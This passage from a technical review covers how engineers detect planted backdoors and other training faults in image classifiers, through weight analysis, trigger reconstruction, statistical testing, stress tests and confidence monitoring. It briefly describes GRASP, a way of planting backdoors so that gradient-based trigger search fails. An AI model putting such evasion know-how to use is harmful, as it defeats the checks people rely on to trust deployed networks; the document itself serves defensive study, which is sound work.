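The teams had most success with two approaches, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. One simple form of weight analysis uses no images. It treats the network as a long list of numbers, subtracts the weights of a reference network, picks the thousand weights that best separate good example networks from bad ones, and fits a weighted sum to them. In the image-classification round of September 2022, this method reached an AUC of 0.99 after learning from 288 example networks. Its AUC was 1.00 for ResNet and 0.96 for MobileNet, the two convolutional designs in that round.

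It worked so well partly because those networks started from public pretrained weights. Fine-tuning keeps the filters in their original order, so weight number 5,000 had the same role in every example. On networks trained from scratch, the AUC was 0.54 (close to guessing) for a small convolutional network on MNIST and 0.71 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Sorting the weights within each layer by size removes the effect of filter order, and it raised these figures to 0.87 and 1.00. But sorting also discards information about position, and on the pretrained ResNets it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80.

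Another check uses only the last layer. When the activations entering this layer are never negative, a class with large positive weights can attract all kinds of image. A backdoor needs this, because the trigger must turn any picture into the target class. So the program adds up the weights for each class and looks for an outlier. For sums of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 3.0, the gap between the highest value and the next is 1.8, or 86% of the range, which would be very unusual for five ordinary values. This check can work on a single network and also identifies the suspected target class. However, Reese and colleagues note that the normal variation differs between designs and collections, so example networks help to set the threshold.

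### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger reconstruction searches for the pattern that would activate a backdoor. A common version takes some clean images and a possible target class, then adjusts a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$ to produce altered images

$$x' = (1-m)\,x + m\,p$$

The mask determines how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The search uses gradients to find the smallest mask that makes the network classify most of the images as the target class, and repeats this for every other class. If nine classes need a mask that covers a third of the picture and the tenth needs only a dozen pixels, the tenth is probably the target of a backdoor.

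In the five image-classification rounds with reported figures, the best detector of this type had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93. The choice of method mattered a lot, as one team scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of these rounds. The search is also slow when there are many classes, but one team cut the time by 62–99% compared with two earlier methods by focusing on the classes whose masks were shrinking fastest.

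Some clean networks also have small patterns that change many answers. Reese and colleagues call these natural Trojans and attribute them to spurious cues in the training data. They cause false alarms in a search for sabotage, but are still worth finding if an engineer wants to know whether a network is trustworthy. To tell natural Trojans from planted ones, a program called Ex-Ray compares the features that the reconstructed pattern changes with those that normally distinguish the two classes. If they largely overlap, it classifies the pattern as natural. Ex-Ray made three existing detectors between 2% and 41% more accurate.

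An attacker can also interfere with the search. One of the TrojAI teams devised GRASP, a way of planting backdoors that changes how the network responds to patterns close to the trigger, so that following the gradients no longer leads to the trigger.

### Unfamiliar networks

The high scores come from rounds in which the example networks and the test networks were made in the same way. To measure how much this helped, the organizers took detectors from three image-classification rounds, held between August 2020 and February 2021, and ran them on the networks from the other two rounds. Many did well only on their own round. None of one leading team's December 2020 detectors worked well on the February 2021 networks. Its February detectors did better on other rounds, with good results on the August networks and reasonable results on the December ones. Another team's February detectors did well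 on their own round but not on either earlier one.

Results also varied within the September 2022 round. One team's detectors correctly judged 95% of ResNet-50s but only 67% of MobileNets. Across all teams with good detectors, accuracy was 87% for networks with more than 15 classes and 76% for those with fewer. Triggers that recolour the whole picture, like a photo filter, were easier to detect than small local patches.

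In a more encouraging experiment, weight analysis with sorting reached an AUC of up to 0.99 on small networks trained on pictures of clothing, even when the test networks had a different trigger from the example networks. So a detector can generalize to a new trigger if the networks' design and task stay the same.

Training example networks for each new design takes a lot of computing time. Reese and colleagues put the training time for one image classifier at 5 to 10 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so a set of 288 would take 1,440 to 2,880 hours. They also report that weight analysis gets harder as networks grow, because a backdoor can spread over more weights and change each of them less.

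A detector that learns from examples is also limited when the fault is an accident, because someone has to know what kind of fault to put in the bad examples. In TrojAI, the bad examples were networks with planted backdoors. An engineer could in principle train 150 networks with one class missing, but would first have to suspect that a class was missing.

### What an alarm leaves open

If one of these detectors flags a new version of an animal classifier and the engineer fears sabotage, the alarm may be enough, because the company can discard the update and keep the old version. After ordinary fine-tuning, the engineer needs to know which animals the classifier now gets wrong, and most of the detectors don't identify them. Weight analysis usually gives only a probability that a backdoor is present. MIST calculates a distance for each class, but Pasini and colleagues did not examine whether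 the classes with the largest distances are the ones the classifier gets wrong.

PaTAS can give a separate trust score for each class, but in one experiment the scores did not track the network's mistakes. Ouattara and colleagues swapped the labels of sixes and nines in a third of the MNIST training images and added a patch to them. They specified which pixels and labels PaTAS should distrust during training. The finished network's trust score was 0.503 for sixes without the patch and 0.884 for threes, so the score pointed to the affected class. Yet the network classified 97.6% of sixes without the patch correctly, almost the same as for threes. With the patch added, it got 99% of sixes wrong, but their trust score was still 0.503.

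An updated classifier can also give wrong answers without triggering an alarm. MIST accepts any update that resembles a normal one, and normal updates can change many answers. When Ricci and colleagues added new classes to an ImageNet classifier in the ordinary way, its answers changed from right to wrong on 9% of the test images for the old classes. A detector that uses such updates as its standard for normal would not be expected to flag this one.

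Whether these methods count as inspection or as another form of measurement depends on the method.

| Method | Networks to compare with | Images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He's bound on stored variance | None | None | The faulty value |
| Last-layer sums | None, but examples help | None | A suspected target class |
| Weight analysis | Hundreds of good and bad examples | None | Probability of a backdoor |
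| PaTAS | A healthy network of the same design | Training images | Trust scores |
| MIST | Trusted earlier version and 15 simulated updates | Clean test set | Alarm or no alarm |
| Trigger reconstruction | Often examples, to set the threshold | Some clean images | A possible trigger and its target class |

Trigger reconstruction is a kind of testing, since it runs the network on altered images and checks how many answers change. Unlike an ordinary test, it uses gradients to choose the images. The other methods don't score answers. MIST needs a test set but not the correct labels, and weight analysis doesn't run the network at all. Their results show that scoring answers isn't necessary to detect a planted backdoor in a convolutional network.

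The evidence better supports a weaker version of the claim, that finding a subtle change usually takes many comparisons of some kind. Instead of thousands of scored images, MIST uses 15 simulated updates and weight analysis uses hundreds of example networks. The exceptions are He's bound and, in part, the last-layer sums, which can be used to assess a network on its own because theory predicts their values for a healthy network. No comparable theory exists for a missing class or blurred faces, and some planted backdoors have been mathematically proven to be undetectable in principle.

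## How many test images does it take to detect a change?

None of the internal checks described so far reliably detects a missing class, so an engineer has to look for one in the network's answers. That can take a few dozen images or more than a million, depending on how the engineer counts the answers.

### The margin of error of one score

A test score comes from a sample of images, and another sample of the same kind would give a slightly different score. If a network is right on a share $a$ of all such images, its score on $n$ random ones has a standard error (the standard deviation from sample to sample) of

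$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 0.43 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many images.

The two hypothetical networks from the first section scored 95.0% and 95.2% on 10,000 images, so their intervals largely overlap. But comparing the intervals ignores the fact that both networks classified the same images. A sample with many hard images lowers both scores but changes the difference between them much less.

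### Counting flips in each direction

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the images that one network gets right and the other gets wrong. Let $b$ be the number of negative flips and $c$ the number of positive ones. If the networks are equally accurate, a flip is as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. In $b+c$ tosses, the difference between heads and tails has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{b+c}$, so the test calculates

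$$z = \frac{c-b}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

By convention, a $z$ value beyond ±1.96 is statistically significant, because chance alone produces one only 5% of the time. With 300 negative and 320 positive flips, $z = 20/24.9 \approx 0.8$. Two equally accurate networks would differ by at least this much about 42% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 0.3 percentage points to a gain of 0.7.

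The test therefore shows no change in accuracy, although 620 answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. An engineer who cares about individual answers has to report the number of flips as well.

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, argue that flips alone are poor evidence of damage. They tested compressed language models on about 25,000 questions. One 8-bit version flipped 8.7% of the answers with no loss of accuracy, while another flipped 9.0% and lost 0.79 points, a highly significant drop. Running the original model a second time flipped 1.3%. Their argument holds for average accuracy, but a flip still matters to a user whose picture is now in the wrong class.

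### Images needed for a half-point drop

Before running a test, an engineer can calculate how large a drop it is likely to detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a paper on answering questions about videos, gives the formula. Solved for the number of images, it reads

$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 0.842)^2\, p}{d^2}$$

Here $p$ is the share of images whose correctness changes and $d$ is the drop in accuracy. The 1.960 is the threshold for significance. The 0.842 moves the expected result far enough past that threshold for 80% of tests to exceed it (80% power).

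For a half-point drop with 6.2% of images flipping, $n = 7.85 \times 0.062 / 0.005^2$, or about 19,500 images. If the engineer tested the two networks on separate samples, each sample would need about 31,000. The advantage of shared images grows as flips become rarer:

| Pair of networks | Images that flip | Shared images needed |
|---|---|---|
| Invented pair with very few flips | 1% | 3,100 |
| Rane's ResNet-50 before and after 8-bit conversion | 2.75% | 8,600 |
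| Invented pair from the first section | 6.2% | 19,500 |
| Yan and colleagues' two ImageNet runs | 12.9% | 40,500 |

Detecting a quarter-point drop would take four times as many images in every row.

With only 10,000 images, a real half-point drop in the invented pair would reach significance about 52% of the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that nothing had changed. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* reports a more extreme case. Two methods answered the same 200 questions, and there were 18 that only the first got right and 17 that only the second got right. The smallest difference this test could detect with 80% power was 8.3 points.

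Small tests also tend to overstate the differences they detect, because only an unusually large observed difference reaches significance. In an example from *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on language tasks, a test with 500 items had about a 25% chance of detecting a real difference between two classifiers. With 2,000 items, the chance was nearly 80%, and significant results overstated the difference by only about 10%.

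### One missing class in a thousand

The usual ImageNet test set has 50,000 images, 50 for each class. A normal ResNet-50 gets about 76% of them right, or 38 images in a typical class. If a network has never seen a backpack, those 38 correct answers become none, and overall accuracy falls by 38/50,000, or 0.08 points. Scores of normal networks already vary by about 0.1 points from seed to seed. (The net loss may be smaller still, since a network that never answers "backpack" also stops making that mistake on pictures of other things.)

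McNemar's test on the whole set doesn't help. Between two normal ImageNet runs, about 6,450 of the 50,000 images switch from right to wrong or wrong to right, and the difference between gains and losses has a standard deviation of about 80 images. A net loss of 38 images gives a $z$ of only about 0.5. By the formula above, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1.75 million images.

The same loss is obvious in the 50 pictures of backpacks. All 38 flips go in the same direction, and the chance of 38 coin tosses all landing on the same side is about 1 in 140 billion. Ten pictures would be enough for a typical class, because a network that normally gets 76% right would miss all ten less than once in a million tries. But in a hard class, where the network normally gets 20% right, it would miss all ten about 11% of the time.

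Most faults do less damage than this, so the engineer often has only a handful of flips to judge. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compare versions of the test for small samples. If a class has seven negative flips and one positive, the formula for $z$ gives a p-value of 0.034. The exact version, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities directly, gives 0.070, so the result is significant at the 5% level only with the formula.

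Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise, the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result and gives 0.039 here. They calculated its false-alarm rate for 9,595 sets of conditions with 10 to 100 pairs, and it never exceeded 5%. The $z$ version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the sets, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. The exact version was conservative, with a rate that seldom exceeded 3%.

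### False alarms from many comparisons

The engineer doesn't know in advance that backpacks are the problem, so has to check all 1,000 classes. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, a normal network will set off about 50 alarms. Even 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of checks. It relies on the fact that the chance of at least one false alarm is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, even if the checks are related. For 1,000 classes and an overall rate of 5%, each class needs a p-value below 0.00005. With the exact test, that takes at least 16 flips that all go the same way, compared with six for a single class tested alone. (The exact test is the safer choice here, since Fagerland and colleagues checked the mid-p version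 only at the 5% level.)

A missing class easily passes this stricter threshold, but a partial loss of accuracy may not. Suppose fine-tuning lowers accuracy on one class from 76% to 60%, with 21% of its images changing from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Detecting that with 80% power takes about 80 images if the engineer checks only this class. If the engineer checks all 1,000 classes, it takes about 240 images per class, or 240,000 in total, which is nearly five times the size of the ImageNet test set. The case for large-scale measurement is strongest for faults like this, which are too small to see in a few dozen images and could be in any class.

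Correction for multiple comparisons also matters when interpreting published results. Kübler and colleagues report that their method can detect accuracy drops of 0.3 points, based on a compressed model that lost 0.29 points. The smallest of the three p-values for that model was 0.025. The study made 17 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value that small about a third of the time. The evidence is much stronger for the drops of 0.61 and 0.79 points, whose p-values were all below 0.001.

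They also propose a test for damage that is limited to one task. It finds the task with the most significant drop, then simulates how large that drop would be if each flip were equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The simulation accounts for the number of tasks, so no separate correction is needed. One compressed model lost only 0.11 points overall, which was not significant (p = 0.21), but the test for the worst task gave p = 0.014. That result could also be chance after 17 comparisons. The same approach should work for image classes.

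Testing many versions of a network on the same images causes a similar problem. Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, calculate how many labelled images would guarantee an accuracy estimate within one point, with 99.99% reliability:

| Use of the test set | Labelled images |
|---|---|
| One version | 46,000 |
| 32 versions, developers see no results | 63,000 |
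| 32 versions, developers learn after each whether it passed | 157,000 |

The last figure is so high because developers can adapt each version to the earlier results. There are $2^{32}$ possible sequences of passes and failures, and the guarantee has to cover the versions that any of them might lead to. If the engineer replaces the test set as soon as one version passes, 63,000 images are enough, because the developers have seen only failures until then.

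### Errors too rare to appear in the test

An error may also be so rare that the test contains no example of it. If a network fails on a share $q$ of images, the chance that it fails on none of $n$ random images is $(1-q)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$, so if a test finds no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. It is accurate for more than about 30 cases. If a classifier doesn't fail on any of 30,000 test images, we can put its failure rate below about 1 in 10,000. If a failure rate of one in a million matters, the test needs three million images.

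The rule gives only a loose limit for groups with few test images. A network that classifies all 50 test pictures of a class correctly could still fail on up to 6% of that class. The limit also applies only to the kind of images in the test, so testing on 30,000 daytime photographs puts no limit on the failure rate at night.

### When more images are not enough

McNemar's test compares two particular networks, which suits an engineer who has fine-tuned or compressed a network and usually wants to know whether the new version is worse than the old one. A suspected training anomaly is a different problem, because the network has no earlier version and any two normal runs differ a little. With enough images, the test would find a significant difference between almost any two networks, including two normal ones.

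The engineer then needs several reference models to find out how much normal runs vary, because the margin of error of a single score doesn't measure this. For a network with 94.4% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.23 points, but Jordan observed a standard deviation of only 0.15 points between runs. The runs varied less because they were all tested on the same images, and nearly all of them classified the easy ones correctly.

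Suppose the engineer has trained $k$ reference models and their accuracies have a standard deviation of $s$. If accuracies follow a bell curve, a suspect stands out at the 5% level when it differs from their average by more than

$$t_{k-1}\; s\,\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{k}}$$

The multiplier $t_{k-1}$ comes from a standard statistical table. It is 12.7 for two models, because two models give a very poor estimate of the spread, and 2.2 for twelve. The table below applies the formula to Jordan's estimates of the real differences between ImageNet runs, which are 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 on sketches. It assumes an unlimited supply of test images.

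| Reference models | Smallest unusual difference, photographs | Smallest unusual difference, sketches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 points | 4.0 points |
| 5 | 0.10 points | 0.78 points |
| 12 | 0.08 points | 0.59 points |
| 50 | 0.07 points | 0.52 points |

Five reference models are far better than two, but going from 12 to 50 helps little. Even with 50 reference models and millions of sketches, a half-point drop on sketches would be hard to tell from normal variation, because normal runs differ by that much. The 0.08-point loss from a missing class is borderline detectable on photographs with 12 models, which is another reason to check each class separately.

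A real test set has a limited number of images, which adds noise to these figures. Real differences made up only about 8% of the variance in Jordan's scores on the ordinary ImageNet test set, so an engineer testing on ordinary photographs should get more images before training many more reference models. On sketches, the benefit of extra images levels off sooner.

### Spending fewer labels

Images are often easy to collect, but someone has to label them. One way to label fewer of them follows directly from McNemar's test. If two networks give the same answer for an image, they are both right or both wrong, so the image doesn't affect the difference in their accuracy. Renggli and colleagues therefore label only the images on which the networks disagree.

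In the invented pair, this gives exactly the same $z$ from 620 to 800 labelled images instead of 10,000. The 19,500-image test for a half-point drop would need about 1,200 to 1,600 labels. But the engineer learns nothing about mistakes that both networks make.

For two networks that disagree on 10% of images, Renggli and colleagues calculate that 2,188 labels are enough to measure the difference in accuracy to within one percentage point, with 99.99% reliability. At five seconds per label, labelling them would take about three hours. Knowing that the networks seldom disagree cuts the number of images needed about tenfold, and labelling only the disagreements cuts the number of labels by another factor of ten. These savings are derived from mathematical bounds, and the actual savings depend on how often the networks disagree.

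The engineer may be able to detect the missing class without labeled images, by counting how often each network predicts each class. A normal network should predict "backpack" for about 50 images in the ImageNet test set, while one trained without any backpack images will probably never predict it.

Other methods save labels when measuring the accuracy of a single network. In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024) sort the unlabelled images into groups by how likely the network is to be right, often judging by its own confidence, and then label a random sample from each group. One label per group would be enough to measure the accuracy if the groups separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but grouping by confidence would save nothing if confidence were unrelated to correctness.

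In tests on a vision transformer, grouping cut the number of labels by a factor of about ten on CIFAR-10 and about five on Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs, but saved none on a third collection, DMLab. An altered network may be confident in its wrong answers, which would reduce the savings. The estimate would still be right on average, because images are chosen at random within each group.

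Active testing goes further by choosing images that are likely to reveal mistakes. This would make the network look worse than it is, so the method in *Active Testing* (2021) corrects for the selection. For example, an image with five times the usual chance of selection counts for only a fifth as much. The paper reports that the method needs significantly fewer labels for the same precision on image collections up to CIFAR-100. In *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022), Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues instead train a second model to predict the network's errors on the unlabelled images, and report that this needs even fewer labels. Their estimate depends more heavily on the second model, which could be a weakness if a fault makes the network fail in ways the second model doesn't predict.

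An engineer can also drop images whose answers are unlikely to change. Kübler and colleagues ran a language model ten times with some randomness and found that its answers to nearly half of about 12,000 questions never changed. The remaining questions still accounted for 86% and 89% of the changed answers in two compressed versions of the model.

For an image classifier, this would mean keeping the pictures whose top two scores are close, where most of Rane's changed answers were. The shortened test would suit a check on compression, but it would be poor at detecting a missing class or a new spurious cue. Those faults can change answers that the old network gave with complete confidence, and the test would leave out those pictures.

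## Which tests reveal what an overall score hides?

A larger test set makes a score more precise, but if it contains no sketches, it can't show that a network has become worse at sketches. To find such damage, an engineer has to decide what the network must do and then choose images that would expose a failure. D'Amour and colleagues describe a stress test as a check on a "contract", an explicit statement of required behaviour that a test could prove false. For example, a contract might state that a network detects a collapsed lung whether or not doctors have already treated it.

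### Three kinds of stress test

The simplest stress test splits an ordinary test set into subgroups and scores each one separately. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is visible on an X-ray, and some networks trained to detect collapsed lungs learned to rely on the tube. Suppose a test set has 1,000 collapsed lungs, 800 with a drain and 200 without. A network that finds 95% of those with a drain and 60% of those without finds 88% overall. Patients without a drain may not have been treated yet, so a missed diagnosis is most dangerous for them. The test is easy to run only if someone has recorded which X-rays show a drain.

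Another kind of stress test measures accuracy on shifted images, which differ from the training images in a chosen way. The engineer can alter existing test images, for instance by adding noise, or collect new ones with a different camera or procedure. These tests can expose damage from fine-tuning on too narrow a collection. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Yuan and colleagues' CLIP ResNet-50 by 16 points on ImageNet but lowered it by two points on shifted images, a loss which only these tests revealed.

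Accuracy on altered images can still hide changes that cancel out. An engineer might test the skin classifier that relied on surgical ink by adding ink to 500 photographs of cancers and 500 of harmless lesions. If the ink switches 40 answers in each group from "harmless" to "cancer", the classifier gets 40 more cancers right and 40 more harmless lesions wrong, so its accuracy stays the same.

Matched pairs avoid this problem. The engineer compares the network's answer for each image with its answer for a copy that differs in one respect, and counts how often the two answers differ:

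$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i) \neq f(T(x_i))\right]$$

Here $T$ is an alteration that should not affect the answer. In the ink example, $C$ is 80/1,000, or 8%. The test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because they are the same for both copies. Ink also covers some of the skin, so as a control the engineer should check that a neutral mark of the same size changes fewer answers.

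The table matches some of the anomalies from earlier sections to tests that would reveal them.

| Anomaly | Test | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Class missing from training | Accuracy for each class | Near zero for one class |
| Faces blurred in training | Accuracy with and without faces | Unusually low with faces |
| Huskies in snow labelled "wolf" | Accuracy on huskies in snow, with corrected labels | Most answers are "wolf" |
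| Fine-tuning on photographs only | Accuracy on sketches | Lower than before |
| Mark or ink learned as a cue | Pairs with and without the mark | Answers move towards one class |
| Backdoor | Pairs with and without the trigger | Nearly all answers become one class |
| Answer depends on the rest of the batch | Same image in two different batches | Any change in the scores |

Most of these tests require the engineer to suspect the problem already.

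### Is an odd result abnormal?

A network that scores 58% on sketches may be damaged, or sketches may be hard to classify. To tell which, the engineer can give the same test to several reference models.

Suppose five reference models score 60%, 61%, 62%, 63% and 64% on sketches. Their mean is 62% and their standard deviation is 1.58 points. By the formula in the previous section, a suspect is unusual at the 5% level if its score differs from the mean by more than $2.78 \times 1.58 \times \sqrt{1 + 1/5} \approx 4.8$ points. So a score of 58% is within the normal range and 57% is just outside it.

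A simpler rule, which doesn't assume a bell curve, is to flag the suspect network if it scores lower than every reference model. With $k$ reference models, a normal network has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of scoring lowest, so the engineer would need 19 to bring the false-alarm rate down to 5%.

D'Amour and colleagues also check whether stress-test scores follow ordinary accuracy and whether the differences between networks are systematic. If stress-test scores rise and fall with ordinary accuracy, a suspect network may just be slightly worse in general. If its extra mistakes have something in common, such as a background, they are less likely to be due to chance. D'Amour and colleagues caution that retraining samples only some of the networks a procedure could produce, so a score slightly outside the range of the reference models is weak evidence of a fault.

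The reference models must also be free of the suspected anomaly. To check for reliance on surgical ink, for example, the engineer would have to train them on photographs without ink. If the network has been fine-tuned, the engineer should compare it with other fine-tuned copies of the same original.

### Searching for subgroups nobody has named

Several programs look for failing subgroups automatically. They need a labelled test set, but not labels for the subgroups. Domino, for example, uses a network like CLIP to convert each image into a list of numbers. It then groups similar images on which the classifier makes similar mistakes. Finally, it uses the same network to find a phrase that matches each group, such as "birds on water".

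Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 test cases to measure how well a program can find subgroups on which a classifier does badly. In each case, the researchers knew the subgroup but the program didn't. The cases used photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The classifier did badly on a subgroup for one of three reasons: the subgroup was rare in training, it broke a misleading correlation, or many of its training labels were wrong.

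Domino found 36% of the subgroups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the subgroup's exact name in 35% of cases. It missed the rest even though every case contained a failing subgroup. The real classifiers in the experiment were at least ten points less accurate on that subgroup than elsewhere, and a smaller gap would probably be harder to find.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, introduced a more direct method, MCSD. It links each image to its most similar neighbours and gives each image $i$ a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1, choosing the weights to maximize

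$$\sum_i w_i\, l_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, q_{ij}$$

Here $l_i$ is the classifier's loss on image $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is one of the nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise. A limit on the sum of the weights keeps the group small. Suppose two groups of ten images have the same total loss. If each image in the first group has four of its nearest neighbours in that group, and no image in the second has any, the first group scores $40\lambda$ higher. MCSD therefore gives higher scores to mistakes on similar images, which are easier for a person to interpret.

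The table compares four methods on the image and other test cases that Eyuboglu and colleagues published. Each figure is the share of a method's ten highest-ranked images that belonged to the failing subgroup.

| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare subgroup | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
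| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD did best in every column, but spurious cues were still the hardest problem. Even with MCSD, more than half of the ten images came from outside the failing subgroup.

Results can be much better when the classifier itself uses concepts that people understand. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) used networks that first predict concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then choose a label from those predictions alone. Its program takes the images the network got wrong, finds the concepts that most affect the answer, and groups the images by their scores for those concepts.

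On four image collections with known failing subgroups, 78–100% of CB-SLICE's ten highest-ranked images belonged to the right subgroup. Domino achieved 41–86% on the same networks. Konforti and colleagues suggest that part of CB-SLICE's advantage comes from grouping only mistakes. This also makes the comparison uneven. A failing subgroup makes up a larger share of the mistakes than of the whole test set, so choosing at random from the mistakes would do better than choosing at random from all images.

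CB-SLICE also found an unexpected problem in a classifier that distinguishes land birds from waterbirds. In most of the training photographs, the background matched the type of bird, so land birds on water were a known weak point, though the network classified about 80% of them correctly. One group of mistakes occurred mainly because the network wrongly judged some land birds to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the collection were waterbirds.

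The method doesn't work on an ordinary ResNet-50, because it needs both a network built around concepts and training images labelled with those concepts. On an ordinary network for the same bird task, 53% of the ten images Domino ranked highest were from the right subgroup, but only 5% of the whole group were.

All these programs choose a subgroup with many errors from many possible ones, so its error rate on the images used for the search tends to be too high. The engineer needs new images of the suspected subgroup to confirm that the network fails on it.

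### Monitoring confidence

Once a network is in use, new images usually arrive without correct labels, but the engineer can still monitor the network's confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. Sun and Lampert (2019), in *KS(conf)*, found that this works poorly for single images. They gave five convolutional networks photographs of ten kinds of animal absent from the training data. The confidence scores overlapped so much with the usual ones that no test based on a single score could have had a detection rate more than 20 percentage points above its false-alarm rate.

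Their method uses batches instead. It first records the network's confidence on many normal images. For a new batch, it then compares the share of images below each confidence level with the usual share, and takes the largest gap. If 40% of images usually have a confidence below 0.9 and 47% of the new batch do, the gap at that level is 0.07. The program raises an alarm if the largest gap exceeds

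$$\theta \approx \sqrt{\frac{-\ln(\alpha/2)}{2m}}$$

where $m$ is the number of images in the batch and $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate. For 1,000 images and a rate of 1%, the threshold is 0.051, so the gap of 0.07 would raise an alarm.

With these settings, the method detected every unusual situation in Sun and Lampert's main comparison. A simpler test, which checks only whether average confidence has fallen, completely missed four of the ten animals. One of them was the bobcat, for which the networks were more confident than usual even though they had not been trained on any bobcats.

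The method is much less sensitive when only a few images change. A change that affects 1% of images can shift the share of images below any given confidence level by at most 0.01. Lowering the test's threshold to 0.01 would require a batch of about 26,500 images, and lowering it to 0.001, for a change that affects one image in a thousand, would require about 2.6 million. An hourly test with a 1% false-alarm rate would raise a false alarm about every four days, and Sun and Lampert point out that people start to ignore alarms that are wrong too often.

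An alarm doesn't show whether the images or the network changed. The engineer can find out by rerunning the network on a fixed set of images. If the confidence scores on those images have changed, the network or the machine that runs it must have changed. But confidence can change while accuracy stays the same, and it can stay the same while the network confuses two classes.

A more direct approach after an update is to keep the old version running in the background, record the images on which the two versions disagree, and have a person label a sample of them.

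### Predicting accuracy without labels

Some methods estimate accuracy itself. One of them, ATC, uses labelled images to set a confidence threshold. If a network gets 90% of these images right, ATC finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceed. If 75% of new images exceed that level, ATC predicts an accuracy of 75%.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 collections, two of them text, using 1,444 trained models. For each collection, they measured how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, using rank correlation. A correlation of 1 means the order was exactly right, 0 means there was no relation, and −1 means the order was reversed. They counted a method as effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

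The table shows three of the best methods overall. Agreement estimates accuracy from how often networks agree with one another. COTT compares the labels a network predicts for new images with the mix of correct labels in ordinary data.

| Test images | ATC | Agreement | COTT | Effective methods, of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial damage | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 5 |
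| ObjectNet | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 4 |
| Wildlife, new camera locations | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 | 1 |
| Blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | −0.83 | 0 |
| X-rays of women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 | 1 |

Nearly all the methods worked on artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images, but nearly all failed on subgroups that break a spurious correlation. For example, the networks had learned to associate blond hair with women, so they were often confidently wrong about blond men. A method that relies on confidence will then overestimate their accuracy on this group. Five of the methods worked fairly well when tested on one class at a time in PACS, where there was no strong spurious correlation, so the small size of a group is not a problem in itself.

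COTT's strongly negative results may also arise because every image in the waterbird subgroup has the same correct label. The better a network is, the more often it predicts "waterbird", and the further its predictions are from the usual mix of labels. COTT therefore gives the best networks the lowest scores, and an engineer who used it to choose a network for these images would tend to choose one of the worst.

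Even the high correlations are of limited use for checking an update, because most of the comparisons included networks of different designs, whose accuracies can be far apart. Ranking such networks correctly doesn't show that a method could detect a half-point drop in accuracy between two versions of one network.

### Checking individual answers

Other programs try to decide whether each answer is right. Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues tested three such programs in *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (2024). They had access to only one image classifier, a convolutional network that misclassified 1,955 of 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

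SelfChecker's published image results have been reproduced. The program compares a new image's activations in each layer with those of training images and finds the class they most resemble. If most of the layers it uses point to a different class from the network's final answer, it raises an alarm. It flagged 64% of the network's mistakes and 3% of its correct answers, so 84% of its alarms were justified. That share depends on how often the network is wrong. If it were wrong on 1% of images, only about 18% of alarms would be justified at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

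SelfChecker also treats the training data as normal. If a network has learned a spurious cue from those data, its layers may all indicate the same wrong class, leaving no disagreement for SelfChecker to flag.

The results for the other two checkers are doubtful. DeepInfer, which derives conditions for a correct answer from the network's weights, could not process images until Pinconschi and colleagues modified it. They reported a correlation of 0.63 between its alarms and the network's mistakes, close to SelfChecker's 0.68. But the counts used to calculate the 0.63 would mean that the network made 4,401 mistakes, more than twice the true number. The two counts of DeepInfer's own errors add up to exactly 1,955, which suggests that the researchers put some images in the wrong categories.

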